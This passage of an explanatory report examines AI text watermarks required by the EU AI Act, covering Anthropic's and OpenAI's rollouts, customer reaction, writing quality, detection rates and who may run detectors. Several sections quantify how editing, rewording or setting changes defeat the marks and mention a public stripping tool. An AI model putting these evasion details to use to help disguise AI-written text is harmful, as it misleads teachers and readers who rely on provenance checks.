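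Anthropic and OpenAI both acted in response to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that an amending regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply, and that most of the chatbots people used that summer were in this group. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law. The feasibility condition matters for text because no known text watermark survives a complete rewrite.

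It is unclear how far OpenAI's rollout has progressed. The company promised the EU watermark within weeks, but on 6 November the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that it had reached individual users. Sander and colleagues write that OpenAI "deploys textGrain", which could refer only to the API option. The December deadline has now passed, and Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as services that had to comply.

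### Whether customers leave

In OpenAI's 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a competitor did not. Claude's users faced roughly that situation in August 2026. ChatGPT still had no text watermark, and half of all consumers used it, against roughly a tenth for Claude, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*

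凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, says that dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of Anthropic's watermark. Business Insider interviewed four, including Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy. He had cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month and was moving to other companies' tools. Others worried that their work for clients, such as programming projects, would show signs of AI use. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement.

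If Anthropic is right, the immediate loss was much smaller than OpenAI's survey might have led its leadership to fear. But the evidence is weak. Anthropic published no figures, and it made the statement within a week of the announcement, when many subscribers may not have heard about the watermark. The survey also asked whether people would use ChatGPT less, which they can do without cancelling. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, particularly from the students who had the most to fear from a detector in 2023.

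Claude users also had less reason to switch than the survey question implied. About 190 organisations, including several other major AI providers, had signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, so anyone leaving Claude for ChatGPT could expect a watermark there soon, at least in Europe. Anthropic's experience is therefore better evidence about a watermark that the law requires of everyone than about one that OpenAI might have introduced alone in 2023.

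Gemini watermarks its text and still has a very large audience. About 40% of consumers used it in the second quarter of 2026, by MIDiA's count, though many of them probably didn't know about the watermark. Masnick (2026) noted in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that people were angry with Anthropic even though Google appeared to have been doing something similar already. The announcement may have put people off more than the watermark itself.

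OpenAI has limited its competitive risk by turning the watermark on by default only in the EU. Outside Europe, Claude's text is watermarked but ChatGPT's normally isn't, so Anthropic now bears the risk that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

### Whether it harms the writing

Claude's watermark also drew complaints that it would make the writing worse, but experts rejected them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Like Aaronson's scheme, the watermark changes only where the randomness comes from. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with moves taken from the digits of pi instead of rolls of a die. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards where they came from.

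Google tested this on real users by sending part of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model. It found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings between that model and the ordinary one. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports that its internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Ratings like these could miss a slight effect, and both companies were testing their own products, but the results agree with the mathematics.

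Variety is harder to preserve because adding true randomness, which keeps the Gumbel-max watermark from repeating its answers, also weakens the mark. Sander and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for any watermark that leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, since the evidence it gains per token cannot exceed the entropy it removes.

textGrain sets that trade-off explicitly. At each step, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers, one row for each block. The key also selects one column. The program then makes blocks with high numbers in that column more likely, but only until the key accounts for a set share of the token's entropy, and draws the actual token with fresh randomness. Over all the columns, the increases and decreases cancel out. The detector rebuilds the table, looks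 up the number for each token and adds up the scores with the same logarithmic formula that Aaronson used.

### Whether the mark survives editing

OpenAI tested textGrain's detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology text, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", as expected for text that leaves the model little choice of words.

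These figures can't be compared directly with the 2024 tool's 99.9%, because OpenAI never published the conditions behind that number. Even textGrain's results depend heavily on the test. Sander and colleagues ran their own version of textGrain on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answering general questions. They detected a higher share of 200-token answers than OpenAI did, even though they allowed only a tenth as many false positives.

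| textGrain test | Passage length | False positive rate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, psychology | 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| OpenAI, psychology | 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
| Meta, general questions | 200 tokens | 0.1% | about 89% |
| Meta, with speculative decoding | 200 tokens | 0.1% | about 67% |
| Meta, with textGrain's own form of speculative decoding | 200 tokens | 0.1% | about 84% |

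The last two rows involve speculative decoding, a common way to make models faster in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a drafted token, it supplies a replacement, and with many watermarks the replacement carries a weaker signal or none. textGrain's method keeps most of the signal, but in Meta's test the model produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. SynthID-Text matched textGrain at 89% without speculative decoding but fell further with it, to 50%. A company that serves millions of users may therefore have to choose between a weaker watermark and a slightly slower model, a trade-off that OpenAI did not mention in 2024.

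Editing does much more damage. Rijo reports that detection of textGrain fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI's earlier watermark might not have been much easier to detect after so many changes. If it used five-token sequences like the prototype, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens would leave about 24% of the sequences intact. In the idealised 400-token example, the expected score would fall from 600 to about 447. A 1% false positive rate would require a threshold of about the same score, so the detector would catch about half of such texts.

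Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared the Gumbel-max and textGrain watermarks mathematically. They consider a text of n tokens in which a fraction of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing. The chance that the model picks something other than its most likely token is about n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text. As texts get longer, the best possible detector can find the Gumbel-max watermark whenever 2p + q is below 1. TextGrain with a fixed number of columns has a stricter condition, that 2p + 2q must be below 1.

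As a rough example, suppose the watermark survives in one token out of ten in a 10,000-token text, so that p is 1/4. Detection of the Gumbel-max watermark starts to fail when the model departs from its most likely token only about 1% of the time, while detection of textGrain starts to fail at about 10%. The formulas ignore constant factors, so real thresholds could be quite different. When the model's choices stay unpredictable however long the text is, q is zero and both watermarks tolerate the same amount of editing, so textGrain's disadvantage is in predictable text.

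The reason is how much an unlikely word can add to the detector's score. With the Gumbel-max watermark, a candidate with a 1% probability needs an exceptionally high random number to win. When it does, it adds about 5.2 to the score on average, compared with 1 for a token in unwatermarked text. In textGrain, the key can at most favour an unlikely block in the column where its number is highest. With ten columns, for example, that number is at best the highest of ten, which adds no more than about 2.9 on average.

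Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that the randomness textGrain keeps does not explain why it is harder to detect. They construct a variant of the Gumbel-max watermark that removes as much entropy as textGrain but remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not. They also show that textGrain could match Gumbel-max if the number of columns grew fast enough with the length of the text, although OpenAI would then need a better detector than one that adds up the scores.

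Claude's watermark has similar weaknesses. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove it completely, but replacing every word will. MIDiA reports that a free tool for removing it appeared on GitHub within 24 hours. Some older Claude models may not reliably watermark text when a developer changes settings such as the temperature, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, so people may not need to edit the text at all.

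OpenAI was right that a determined person can defeat these watermarks, but the tests on unedited text also support its critics. A student who pasted in an unedited 300-word psychology answer would probably be caught, and changing every fourth word by hand would take about 75 edits. It is unknown how many students would use a program to make those edits.

### People who use AI to edit or translate

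The stigma that OpenAI feared for non-native English speakers differs from a classifier's errors because it can arise even when the detector is right. The risk depends on what the person asked for. Villarroya feared that the watermark would remain even if Claude had only checked the spelling or corrected citations in his own text. Anthropic answers that the watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses, so a few corrections may leave too little to detect. With the scoring from the earlier Gumbel-max example, 20 corrected tokens in a 400-token essay, each a choice between two equally likely options, would raise the expected score from 400 to 410, or half a standard deviation. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this happens to fit the AI Act's exemption for standard editing.

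In a translation, by contrast, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the detector couldn't distinguish the result from an essay Claude had written from scratch. Companies face the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press releases that people drafted and Claude cleaned up or translated.

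Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Masnick argues that the harm will therefore fall mostly on people who use the technology properly. This limitation supports the objection OpenAI made in 2024, at least for translation and heavy rewriting, though nobody has yet published figures on how often it harms people. Schools could avoid much of the harm by allowing translation and asking students to declare it, but they would need to know what the detector's result means.

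### Who may check a text

Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" that the EU law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). The article appeared on the day of the December deadline.

OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector from researchers and expert organisations, and decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview open to a broader list of organisations, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations. A university can therefore apply to check for Claude's watermark, but it is less clear that an ordinary school would qualify for OpenAI's detector. In 2024, OpenAI's staff discussed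 giving its earlier detector directly to educators.

Restricting access makes it harder for people who use the stripping tool on Claude's text to check whether it worked. OpenAI wanted this protection when it worried about a public detector. It still plans to release textGrain's technology as open source, but that may not help people strip watermarks much as long as the company keeps its key secret.

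Teachers would also need more than one detector, because each company has its own key and Anthropic's detector cannot recognise another company's text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the setting in OpenAI's tests, a student who wrote 40 essays without AI would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag with one detector and about 70% with three, if errors are independent. A detector for schools would need a much stricter setting, and would then miss more short or edited AI-written texts.

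Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text has no watermark by default, which is a bigger obstacle for teachers than lack of access to the detector. A school in Maryland could have OpenAI's detector and still find nothing in an essay that a student had copied straight from ChatGPT.
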